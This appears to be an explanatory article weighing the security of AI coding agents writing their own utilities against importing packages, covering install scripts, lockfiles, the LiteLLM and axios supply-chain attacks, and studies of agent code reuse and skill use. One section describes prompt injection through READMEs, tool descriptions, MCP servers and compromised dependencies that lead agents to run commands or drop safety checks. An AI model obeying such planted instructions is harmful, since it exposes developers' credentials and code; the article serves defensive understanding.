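# Generated code or vetted dependencies: the security trade-offs when AI agents write their own utilities

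## What an agent trusts when it imports code and when it writes it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists what such agents did on their own in 2026, including installing packages, reaching the network and pushing changes to shared code. Many developers also turn on automatic approval. The agent then works with all of the developer's permissions and very little supervision.

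Much of an agent's coding work calls for small, familiar functions, such as unpacking an archive or making a random identifier. The agent can use a component that someone else has written, or it can write the code itself. Either way, a computer runs instructions that the person in charge did not write and may never read. The choice affects who could have tampered with the code and who fixes it if it is wrong. Some practitioners want agents to generate small utilities and avoid outside packages. Others want agents to rely on actively maintained packages. A third group cares less about where code comes from than about limiting what any code can access when it runs.

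### Where the functionality comes from

Some tools come with the agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, packages them as "skills". *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that the agent opens when a task requires them. For example, the PDF skill includes a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF, and Claude can run the script without reading it first.

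Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends bundled scripts even where the model could write its own, because they are more reliable than generated code and work the same way each time. This is a vendor's advice about reliability, given without measurements, and it doesn't establish whether bundled scripts are more secure. Using one still means trusting whoever wrote it. Anthropic tells users to audit any skill from a less trusted source, because a malicious one could direct Claude to send private data elsewhere. A bundled script becomes a *vetted component* only when someone has examined and approved it, and the approval covers only what that person saw. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. OWASP warns that a malicious server can change a tool's definition after a user has approved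 it.

Most ready-made code comes in packages, which are bundles of code published under a name and version number, usually on a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An agent can add a package to a project permanently or run it once. Agent Skills' *Using scripts*, a guide to the skill format, describes commands such as npx and uvx that fetch a package and run it in one step. It also describes scripts that list the packages they need in their own file, so that a tool called uv can install them and run the script with a single command. Such a script brings in code from the registry, so whoever approves it has to consider the packages as well.

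Finally, the agent can write *generated code*, which here means code written for the task in place of an existing component. Generated code often needs nothing beyond the standard library, the collection of functions that comes with a programming language. If it does import a package, the user takes on the risks of both the generated code and the package. Sometimes the environment limits the agent's options. According to Anthropic, skills on its claude.ai site can install packages from npm and PyPI, while skills that run through its developer interface have no network access and cannot install anything. There the agent can use only what is already installed and what it writes itself.

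### Code that runs once and code that ships

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the contents of a downloaded archive. The agent writes twenty lines of Python, runs them and deletes them. This is *one-off code*, and usually nobody reads it before it runs. Any harm happens within seconds and can affect every file, password and network connection the agent can reach.

The same twenty lines become *committed code* if the agent saves them into a project that other people will use. Committed code can go through tests, automated scanners and a colleague's review before release. OWASP also calls for a named human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. But agents often run new code to see whether it works before anyone reviews it, so committed code poses the same risk to the developer's machine as one-off code, plus a longer-lasting risk in the product. If the product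 ships with a flaw, that flaw matters for every archive users upload for as long as the product is in use, rather than only for the one archive a discarded script opened.

A package that an agent fetches with npx for a single command may leave no entry in the project's files, in which case a reviewer who looks only at the proposed changes will not see it.

### What comes with a package

A *dependency* is someone else's code that a program imports, usually as a package. Packages have their own dependencies, called *transitive dependencies*, which the installer also fetches. A developer who asks for one package may end up with dozens, including some by authors they didn't choose. Each author, and anyone who takes over an author's account, gains some ability to change what the finished program does. The points at which an attacker could do this make up the program's *attack surface*.

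Projects often accept a range of versions of a dependency. A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in a file called package.json, and *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example of a project that requests the package Fastify at version "^5.6.0". The caret permits compatible later releases with the same major number, so a future installation might bring 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. The project can receive fixes this way without anyone editing its code, but it can also receive a sabotaged release.

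A lockfile stops package versions from drifting between installations. According to npm's documentation, *package-lock.json* describes the exact tree of packages that an installation produced, so that later installations can produce an identical tree. If that tree contained a bad version when npm wrote the file, everyone who installs from it gets the bad version too. Pinning (fixing a dependency to an exact version) and allow-lists (which name the only packages an agent may use) also have limits.

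Installing a package can also run code, because some packages include *install scripts*, commands that run during installation, for example to compile part of the package for the user's machine. Deno's *Run npm lifecycle scripts* cites the database package better-sqlite3 as one that does not work without its build script. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, and The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reports that, according to GitHub, this included the scripts of every transitive dependency. Version 12 changed the default in July 2026, and scripts now run only if the project has explicitly allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. The block also covers a compile step that npm used to start automatically for packages with no install script, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes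 for npm v12* (2026). Projects on older versions of npm keep the old default unless someone changes it.

Installing a Python package can also run its code. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* distinguishes wheels, which contain exactly the files to copy into place, from source distributions, which Python's installer, pip, has to build first. When pip cannot find a suitable wheel, it falls back on a source distribution, and the build runs code that the package controls, with the user's permissions. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* repeats Christopher Ariza's finding that 454 of the top 1,000 packages on PyPI still ship a setup.py, the older kind of build program. This count is a poor measure of how often these programs run, since pip skips them when it finds a suitable wheel, but newer build systems also run code during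 a build.

### Four routes to harm

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public database of packages that are harmful by design. The database, *malicious-packages*, counts a package as malicious if installing or using it would call for incident response, or if it sends out an identifier that an attacker could use directly in a further attack. It excludes reports of *vulnerabilities*, which are accidental flaws that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability may sit in a program for years without anyone exploiting it, but malicious code only has to run to do harm.

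GitHub publishes *advisories*, public notices that a named version of a named package has a vulnerability. Human curators check the affected versions and the severity before a reviewed advisory goes out. GitHub publishes malware notices without a human reading each one because, as *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains, a queue of several days would help an attacker whose package is stealing credentials. Generated code has no name or version in a registry, so neither kind of notice can identify it.

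Harm can arrive by four routes. One is installation, when an outsider can run code through an install script or a Python build. This can happen even if the program never uses the package, and reviewing the agent's own code afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

A package can also run malicious code after it is installed. Its code normally runs when a program imports it, with that program's permissions. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes an earlier route through .pth files, small text files that a package can place among the installed code. Every time Python starts, it executes any line in these files that begins with "import", even if no program imports the package. Wheels can include .pth files, so refusing to build source distributions does not keep them out. Attackers used both import-time code and .pth files against popular Python packages in the spring of 2026. A *supply-chain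 attack* harms the users of software, at installation or later, by tampering with the software's components.

Any code can contain accidental flaws, whoever wrote it. To exploit one, an attacker needs only a way to send the program an input that triggers the flaw, not access to the package or the agent.

The remaining route is to influence the model. An agent reads a lot of text while it works, and the model can treat some of that text as instructions. OWASP lists bug reports, README files, changelogs, error messages, web pages and tool descriptions among the places where an attacker can hide such instructions, a technique called *prompt injection*. Rules files, which hold a project's standing instructions for its agents, are especially sensitive because a change to one affects every later session. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that a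 compromised dependency can also feed instructions to the agent. The agent may then run arbitrary commands, alter source code or bring in more compromised packages.

The model can also lead the agent to a malicious package even when no attacker has taken part in the conversation. Coding assistants sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, and attackers register malicious packages under those names.

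OWASP (2025) makes a similar division in its list of ten risks for AI agents, which has separate entries for supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes unexpected code execution as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. The table below assumes an agent that already reads outside text and can run commands, and shows how each source of functionality affects each route.

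| Source | Outsider's code at install time | Malicious behaviour in an imported package | Accidental flaw | Influence over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled tool or script | Closes it if the tool needs no packages; opens it if the tool installs its own | Opens a similar route through the tool's publisher; examination before approval narrows it | Unchanged; one repair serves every later use | Opens it further if the model reads the tool's instructions or description |
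| Package from a registry | Opens it; npm 12 blocks scripts until the project allows them | Opens it, for the package and all its transitive dependencies | Unchanged; users share the flaw, and also the advisory and the repair | Opens it further if the agent reads the package's documentation or error messages |
| Generated code that uses only the standard library | Closes it | Closes it | Unchanged; no advisory will name the flaw, and the project must repair it | Unchanged as to who can reach the model, but their influence can now shape the code itself |

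Generated code closes two routes, but only for the component it replaces. A project that drops one package and keeps three hundred others still depends on the people who wrote those three hundred. Influence over the model matters in every row, since an attacker who controls an agent with permission to run commands can do damage without any new utility. Code generation also lets that attacker have the model leave out a safety check, which would look like an ordinary mistake in committed code. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, can contain some of the damage in all three rows.

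### Three cases

How these risks balance depends on the code. A random-identifier function, an archive extractor and a cryptographic library range from a few lines to many thousands, and they fail in different ways.

A random-identifier function makes strings such as the secret part of a password-reset link. JavaScript's built-in Math.random() is an obvious choice for this but an insecure one, and MDN's *Math.random()*, a page in a widely used web reference, rules it out for anything related to security. CodeQL's *Insecure randomness* explains that a small set of starting values determines the generator's whole sequence, so someone who observes the output of a weak generator may be able to predict what follows. The developers of Nano ID, a small package for making identifiers, warn of another common mistake, dividing a random number by the size of the alphabet and using the remainder to pick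 a character. A random byte has 256 possible values, and 256 is four times 62 plus 8. With an alphabet of 62 letters and digits, 8 of the characters therefore each come up 5 times in 256 and the other 54 only 4 times. Importing the function exposes a project to a publisher, and perhaps to code that runs at installation, to save writing a few lines. An agent that generates the function instead could make either of these two mistakes, but a correct version can be short because browsers and Node.js already include a secure source of randomness.

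An archive extractor unpacks zip files and similar formats. Every file in an archive has a name, and a careless extractor joins that name to the destination folder and writes the file there. An attacker can craft an archive containing a name such as ../../evil.sh, where each "../" means one folder up. The extractor then writes outside its folder and may overwrite a program that the computer will run later. The security company Snyk disclosed the problem widely in 2018, and its *Zip Slip Vulnerability* describes it in both libraries and hand-written snippets that programmers shared. It was especially common in Java, which had no central library for the job. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* recommends checking, before extracting each file, that its path lies inside the destination folder. An imported extractor makes the user depend on its publisher and exposes them to any such flaw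 in the library, but the maintainers can fix the flaw for everyone who updates. A generated extractor may lack the check, and tests with ordinary archives will not reveal the omission, because archiving tools do not normally produce names that lead outside the folder.

A cryptographic library encrypts data, checks signatures and handles secret keys. OWASP's *Cryptographic practices* tells developers not to use custom algorithms, and OWASP's *Codereview Cryptography* also warns against custom implementations of standard ones. *Cryptography Guidelines* advises developers not to write their own implementation of AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Faulty encryption is hard to spot from its output, because a program that reuses a value it should generate afresh for each message can still encrypt and decrypt every test message correctly. Importing a library exposes the user's keys to its publisher,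 so a malicious release could do enormous damage, but if an agent writes the library itself, everything it encrypts is at risk from errors that few reviewers would recognise.

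## How often coding agents rewrite code that already exists

Coding agents often write new versions of functions that a project already contains. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues measured this with a benchmark called RepoReuse. They gave agents 75 programming tasks inside five mature Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. Each task had five turns, and in each turn the agent had to write a new file containing three functions. These files stayed in the project, so in later turns the agent could build on its own code as well as the library's.

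A separate model wrote the tasks and, for each turn, a reference solution that had to call certain existing functions. The instructions described what the new code should do but never named the library functions that would help. From the second turn on, they did list the functions the agent had written earlier and encouraged it to reuse them. Ma and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) in two agent frameworks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which are software that connects a model to files and commands. The eight combinations produced 3,000 turns.

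### What counts as reuse

RepoReuse checks whether the agent's code calls the same existing functions that the reference solution calls. If the agent writes its own function under the same name and calls that instead, it doesn't count.

The benchmark also records which lines of code the agent opened during the turn. If the agent neither opened nor called a function, it probably never found it. If the agent opened the function but didn't call it, the information was available to the agent. One line is enough to count as opening a function, so an agent may meet this threshold without using what it displayed.

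An agent may leave out a function that the reference solution calls because it solved the task another way, without rewriting that function. Ma and colleagues therefore count new code as a reimplementation only if it doesn't call the existing function but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls, excluding Python's built-in ones. For example, if an existing function calls five helpers, new code that bypasses it and calls four of them is a reimplementation. The test applies only to functions with at least three such helpers, so it misses copies of very simple functions, including many of the small utilities that agents are most likely to write for themselves.

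### Less reading and more duplication

The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and framework.

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions that the agent called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Relevant functions of its own that the agent called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Tasks with at least one reimplementation so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

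Agents read much less of the library as the tasks went on, but they called its functions almost as often. Ma and colleagues think the agents were copying calls they had seen in their own earlier code. Reuse of the agents' own functions fell by much more. Failure to find them cannot be the reason, because every combination opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions.

The last row is cumulative, since a task stays in the count once it contains a reimplementation, so the steep change does not necessarily mean that agents' behaviour gets worse. If agents had a constant 13.8% chance of duplicating something in each turn, about 52% of tasks would contain a duplicate by the fifth turn, which is close to the observed share. The row is good evidence that duplicates accumulate, but the fall in agents' reuse of their own functions is better evidence that they behave differently late in a task.

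Pass rates barely changed over the five turns, so a team that judges an agent by its test results would not notice the rewriting. In one seaborn task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The next turn asked for summaries of centred values, and the instructions named the function. The agent opened the function's full source, then wrote the same logic again from scratch. Its file passed all ten tests but ran to 262 lines, against 68 for the reference solution, which called the existing function. Even so, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash had the best record on reuse. In the framework where it did better, it missed 24.3% of the relevant library functions and 13.6% of its own, while Qwen3.7-plus missed about half of the library functions and about a third of its own.

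### Why better information is not enough

Ma and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to reuse is the agent's disposition, meaning its readiness to build on code it has already seen. They tested this by running Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode with no note about its earlier work, with a list of its functions and what each one did, or with the complete source code. The agent called 30.0% of its own relevant functions with no note, 67.8% with the list, and 29.2% with the source code. With the source code, 94.7% of tasks contained a reimplementation by the fifth turn.

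An agent with the complete source in its instructions has all the information it needs to call a function, so a lack of information doesn't explain the low figure. The list may have worked better because of its format, or because it came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, which the source code version lacked. All three versions included a more general line about reusing existing modules. In either case, a project can change the behaviour by changing the agent's instructions. The experiment covered only one model in one framework.

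RepoReuse covers only part of the choice between a package and generated code, because it tested agents inside a library where they could call existing code and did not record whether they would have installed a package to do the same job. It also focused on the library's internal functions, which are harder to find than the documented functions of a popular package.

### Packages or new code

Earlier evidence on packages seems to point the other way. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) put 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six chat models and listed the libraries that the answers imported. Of the 87 distinct libraries, 54% were third-party, 41% were from Python's standard library, and 5% matched neither.

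This is weak evidence that models import too much. Latendresse and colleagues counted each library once, so a standard-library module used in fifty answers counted the same as a third-party package used in one. Some of the questions were about a particular third-party library, which any sensible answer would import. The models were all from 2024 and were answering questions rather than working as agents in a project.

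*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project's code, made by five coding agents in real projects. It found that 29.5% imported at least one library but only 1.3% added a new dependency. So when agents used a package, it was usually one the project already had. Imports varied greatly by language. In Python, 33.1% of pull requests imported something from the standard library and 26.6% imported an external package, while in TypeScript and JavaScript the figures were 11.1% and 38.1%.

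Twist and Zhang point out that nobody has established how often a good developer would import a library in the same situations, so their figures can't show whether agents use libraries too much or too little. They also suggest that agents may add few dependencies because they struggle to install packages. Many pull requests are small changes that would not need a new package whether a person or an agent wrote them.

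An agent has more freedom in a new project. The research firm Amplifying tested this in *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026), using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four starter projects. The prompts asked for features such as caching (storing recent results so the program doesn't have to fetch them again) without naming a tool. With Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the agent wrote its own code in 21.4% of the 761 cases where Amplifying could identify a choice. The share was 11% with the older Sonnet 4.5. For caching, it rose from 0% with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5.

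Fable 5 chose Stripe, a hosted payment service, every time a project needed payments. Amplifying's categories mix packages with hosted services, so an agent that wrote custom code did not always turn down a package. Sometimes the agent had little choice. In one login task, it wrote that the obvious service, Supabase, needed an account that only the user could create. In about a third of the custom builds, the agent named a product that could replace its code later. Amplifying sells private versions of this benchmark to software vendors, which have an interest in knowing when agents don't choose their products, but the comparison used the same prompts and projects for each model.

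The security trade-off matters most for logins. Fable 5 wrote its own authentication code in 64% of cases, compared with 52% for Sonnet 4.5. *What Fable Actually Chooses* calls a small local implementation fine for a cache but "worth a second look for auth".

In jedi.be's *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a developer reports that Claude Code also builds from scratch by default and does not suggest existing tools, so he has to point it to existing projects himself. He is describing his own work, mostly small applications, and he often prefers to have a tool written for him anyway. His account is consistent with Amplifying's figures but includes no measurements.

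In these studies, agents use the packages a project already has, seldom add new ones to established projects, and increasingly write simple features themselves in new projects. They also duplicate code they have just read. These findings don't support a single rule that agents import too much or write too much.

### Whether agents use the scripts they are given

Scripts bundled with skills should spare agents from writing fragile or repetitive code, but only if the agents run them. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) notes this benefit in a library of 163 skills for research work.

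No published study appears to count how often agents ignore a bundled script and write their own. The closest measurements are of how often an agent opens a relevant skill. An agent normally sees only a skill's name and a short description until it opens the skill. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) gave eight models 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill available. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each opened it in only 32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose to 65% in OpenAI's Codex framework, so the rate depends on the framework as well as the model.

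Even when the agent had opened the skill, the best combination of model and framework met only 64% of the skill's requirements, weighted by importance. When Han and colleagues put the whole skill in the agent's instructions from the start, agents used it more often but followed it hardly any better. Similarly, agents in RepoReuse read their own functions without calling them.

Results from other tests vary widely. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that across 18 combinations of model and framework, agents usually found the skills, and many failures came afterwards. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, although both had the same framework and skills. In *Skill Roulette* (2026), Lee, Lulla and colleagues plan 20,400 trials to find out what affects whether an agent uses a skill. They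 too will record whether the agent opens the skill, but not whether it replaces the scripts inside.

In *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), agents had a bundled language server, a program that analyses code and reports errors, but did not use it on any of 100 tasks. They checked their work with another script that the test environment provided, so they ignored an available tool but did not write a substitute.

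In *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly studying how agents rewrite existing code. They read the logs of agents that had skills with runnable code, and describe the agents choosing between running that code and rewriting it. In one optimisation task, running the bundled solver directly produced a passing answer. In another attempt, the agent ran the solver, then tried to "repair" the result with further commands and failed. Liu and colleagues don't report how common such cases are.

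### What a duplicate does to security

Suppose a project has an archive extractor that checks, before writing each file, that the file will land inside the destination folder. A developer asks an agent to let users upload themes as zip files, and the agent writes a second extractor without the check. The original is still safe and passes its tests, but an attacker can now use the new feature to upload an archive that writes files outside that folder. A reviewer who knows about the original extractor may assume that the new feature uses it.

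Code that meets RepoReuse's definition of a reimplementation calls most of the same helpers as the original, so any security checks inside those helpers still run. However, the new code lacks any checks written in the original function itself, unless the agent writes them again.

The copies also need separate repairs, so fixing a flaw in the original leaves any copy with the same flaw vulnerable until someone finds and fixes that too. Searching for calls to the original function won't reveal the copy, because the copy doesn't call it. Ma and colleagues warn that duplicates need double fixes and can diverge over time, but they did not test their agents' code for vulnerabilities. Their results therefore show how often agents duplicate code, but not how often this leaves a vulnerability unfixed.

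Rewriting existing code also weakens the case for vetted components. A security team's approval of a bundled script does not cover a replacement the agent writes during a task. If the replacement is one-off code, the agent may have run and deleted it before anyone learns that the approved script was not used.

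## The case for generating small utilities

Some developers welcome agents writing their own functions, at least for small jobs. They argue that every package gives outsiders a way into a program, and that a model can now write many simple functions faster than a developer can find and check a package. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, made this argument on 24 March 2026, the day attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package.

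### Small functions only

*Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror"* (2026) quotes Karpathy's warning: "Every time you install any dependency, you could be pulling in a poisoned package". He suggested using models to "yoink" simple functionality, which means copying the needed part of a library into the project's own code. According to gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026), he had done this himself in February, when he asked Claude to study how torchao, a library for training models with low-precision numbers, implemented one feature and to write a self-contained version. Claude produced 150 lines in five minutes, and they passed his tests. The new code drew on the library's source, but later releases of the library, good or bad, cannot change it.

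In *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen*, Ben Hoyt (2026) concedes that his title is slightly wrong, because the danger comes from "every dependency you update". A developer may examine a package before adding it, but many projects then accept new versions with little review through Dependabot, a GitHub tool that keeps dependencies up to date. Hoyt recommends turning Dependabot off and quotes a Go proverb: "a little copying is better than a little dependency". He doesn't suggest using AI to do the copying, and his argument applies equally to a function that a developer copies by hand. Much of it also supports keeping a package and freezing its version.

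Michael Novati (2026), in *The Scariest Line of Code in JavaScript*, gives the clearest rule for which packages to replace. He asks whether a package solves a problem that is "genuinely hard" or "merely tedious". He would keep packages for hard problems, such as cryptography, database engines, compilers and login protocols. The tedious ones include cookie parsers and wrappers that make the built-in function for web requests slightly more convenient. Novati thinks the case for replacement is strongest in JavaScript, where projects use very many packages, and weaker in Go and Rust, whose developers are more conservative about dependencies.

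Geoffrey Huntley draws a similar line in an essay that Conffab's *what is the point of libraries* (2025) quotes. He would generate a library unless it is critical infrastructure or has network effects, meaning much of its value comes from how many other people use it. He has generated cryptographic code that worked, but he wouldn't trust it. For everything else, he argues that if a function is common enough to have a trustworthy npm package, the model saw plenty of examples of it in training. Nolan Lawson's *The fate of “small” open source* (2025) offers some support from a library author. Lawson wrote blob-util, a collection of small JavaScript functions with more than five million weekly downloads. When he asked Claude for one of them, the result was close to his own version, and he suspects the model had trained on it.

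The case for generating utilities applies to narrow, well-understood functions. A random-identifier function fits well, and a cryptographic library clearly doesn't. An archive extractor is harder to place. It is unsafe unless it checks file paths, but a team that sorts packages by how boring they seem would wrongly group it with the utilities suitable for generation.

Supporters also have practical reasons. Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) argues first that dependencies cause breakage, since a program with 100 of them works only on machines where all 100 will install. In *How Much Of A Library Do You Actually Use?*, Julien Danjou says that when developers measure how much of each dependency their program runs, the figure for most is well under 20%, though he publishes no data set to support this. Low usage helps explain why a short replacement can be enough, but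 it is a poor guide to risk, because malicious code that runs at installation harms a project that uses one function as badly as one that uses fifty. Danjou also says the replacement has to go through the same tests and automated checks as the rest of the project.

Novati's team has gone further than most in replacing dependencies with its own code. Its servers now run on about ten dependencies, and it wrote its own web framework and request handling with heavy use of AI. Novati acknowledges that this gives him a participant's bias, and he reports costs as well as benefits. Some of the generated code needed several rounds of hostile review. The team also found bugs in its own code that the replaced packages had fixed long before, and it found a few of them only after the code was running in production.

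### How attackers reached LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface for calling models from many companies, so it often runs where the API keys for all those companies are stored. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. The paper comes from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. On 19 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of the tool, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system, so projects that had requested an older version could receive the malicious one.

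LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions, used Trivy to scan LiteLLM's code for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Krrish Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, list three weaknesses in that pipeline. It did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff believe the malicious scanner read those credentials while checking the code.

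At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server and ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so the code ran whenever Python started.

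The malware searched for the keys developers use to log in to other machines, along with cloud credentials, database passwords and any secrets in the program's settings. Willison also lists cryptocurrency wallets and the user's command history. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an official-looking address that did not belong to LiteLLM. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the malware also spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run programs together, and left permanent backdoors.

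Many victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks, MCP servers and similar tools could have brought it in as an unpinned transitive dependency. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, received it through a plugin for the code editor Cursor.

McMahon discovered the attack because a bug in the malware froze his laptop. The malware started a second Python process to send out the stolen data. That process triggered the .pth file again, which started another process, and so on. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), he publishes the Claude Code session in which he traced the cause, and says he got PyPI to quarantine the package. Karpathy pointed out that without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

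LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) says they were quarantined at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. Either way, the damage was large. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Projects that had pinned an earlier version were not affected.

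The LiteLLM case only partly supports the argument for generated code. LiteLLM is not a small utility, but a project that calls one model from one company needs only a small part of it, which an agent could write. LiteLLM itself benefited from a similar choice in May 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never imports Mistral's package (LiteLLM, 2026). However, it uses another package, httpx, to send those requests. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM first got in through a security scanner, and nobody making the argument for generated code proposes generating security scanners.

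### Axios and the attacks that followed

Axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests, is a better example for supporters. It has more than 100 million weekly downloads, and Novati had used it as his example of a tedious package before attackers compromised it at the end of March. They took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, within 39 minutes of each other. The only change to the dependencies was a new package, plain-crypto-js, whose install script put a remote-access program on the user's computer and then deleted itself to hide the evidence. The security company Socket detected the malware within six minutes. Willison (2026) thinks the attackers used a leaked npm token, and points out that the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM had no matching releases on GitHub.

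Novati argues that a team with its own thin wrapper would have avoided the attack. This is true if nothing else in the team's project installs axios.

A larger attack came in August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a small storage library, and used it to release a worm (Muncaster, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, 2026). The worm stole publishing credentials from each machine it reached and used them to infect more packages. Muncaster counts more than 430 packages, while TechRadar reports over 1,300 (*New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, 2026). The malicious versions came with valid provenance, a signed record of where a release was built, because the attackers had used the project's real build system.

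Several of the packages ChainDrop infected store or cache data, and caching is the kind of feature for which Anthropic's Fable 5 model usually wrote its own code in Amplifying's tests. But a project that generates its own cache may still depend on these packages indirectly. The Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) says that 1,703 other packages depend on keyv. To remove keyv, a project has to give up every package that needs it, and some of those may be large tools that no one would want to rewrite.

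On 8 October researchers found malware in the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI-generated code in isolation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran when developers installed the package on their own machines, outside Tensorlake's isolation. On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time the project's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that LiteLLM still had 92 million downloads a month after two attacks in seven months.

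Avoiding dependencies does not protect against every attack, as the one in November shows. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) reports that someone used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to add a secret-stealing script to 8,093 repositories. The script ran in at least 1,806 of them. In most cases the attacker put it in the project's automated build instructions, not in a package, so a project with no dependencies would have been just as exposed.

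### What removing packages does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much protection a project might gain. If each of its *n* packages independently has a probability *p* of compromise in a given year, the probability that all of them stay safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses a *p* of 0.01%. That number is only an illustration and doesn't come from any measurement.

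| Change to the project | Packages left | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Remove 20 packages that bring no others | 980 | 9.3% |
| Remove 20 packages that each bring nine others | 800 | 7.7% |

At probabilities this low, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of packages. Replacing 20 packages that have no dependencies removes 2% of the packages and about 2% of the risk. Replacing 20 packages that each bring in nine dependencies removes a fifth of the packages and almost a fifth of the risk, if nothing else in the project needs those dependencies.

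This complicates the argument, because the functions that are safest to generate often come from packages with few or no dependencies. A project gains much more by replacing something like a web framework, as Novati's team did, but that means getting much more code right.

Packages are also unlikely to be compromised independently. One person may maintain dozens of them, and a worm such as ChainDrop uses each stolen account to reach more packages. Suppose instead that the 1,000 packages belong to 100 maintainers with ten each, and that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account infects all ten. If each account has a 0.01% chance of compromise, the chance of at least one incident falls to about 1%, but each incident produces ten malicious packages. Removing one package from each of 20 maintainers would not lower the chance of an incident, because the project would still depend on all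 100 people. To lower it, the project would have to remove every package from at least one maintainer.

The probabilities also vary from package to package. Attackers favour popular packages and those that run near valuable secrets, as LiteLLM does. A compromise harms only the projects that install the malicious version while it is available. A project that updates once a month could easily miss a release that lasts 40 minutes, while one that updates everything to the newest version several times a day is much more likely to install it. The formula leaves out this difference, as well as any flaws in the 20 functions the agent writes as replacements.

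### The model becomes a supplier

Generated code also has a supplier, since its contents depend on the company that trained the model, the training data, and whatever the model reads while it works. Huntley's point about training data therefore implies a risk. If a model can write a common function because it was trained on many public examples, people who publish code have some influence over what it writes.

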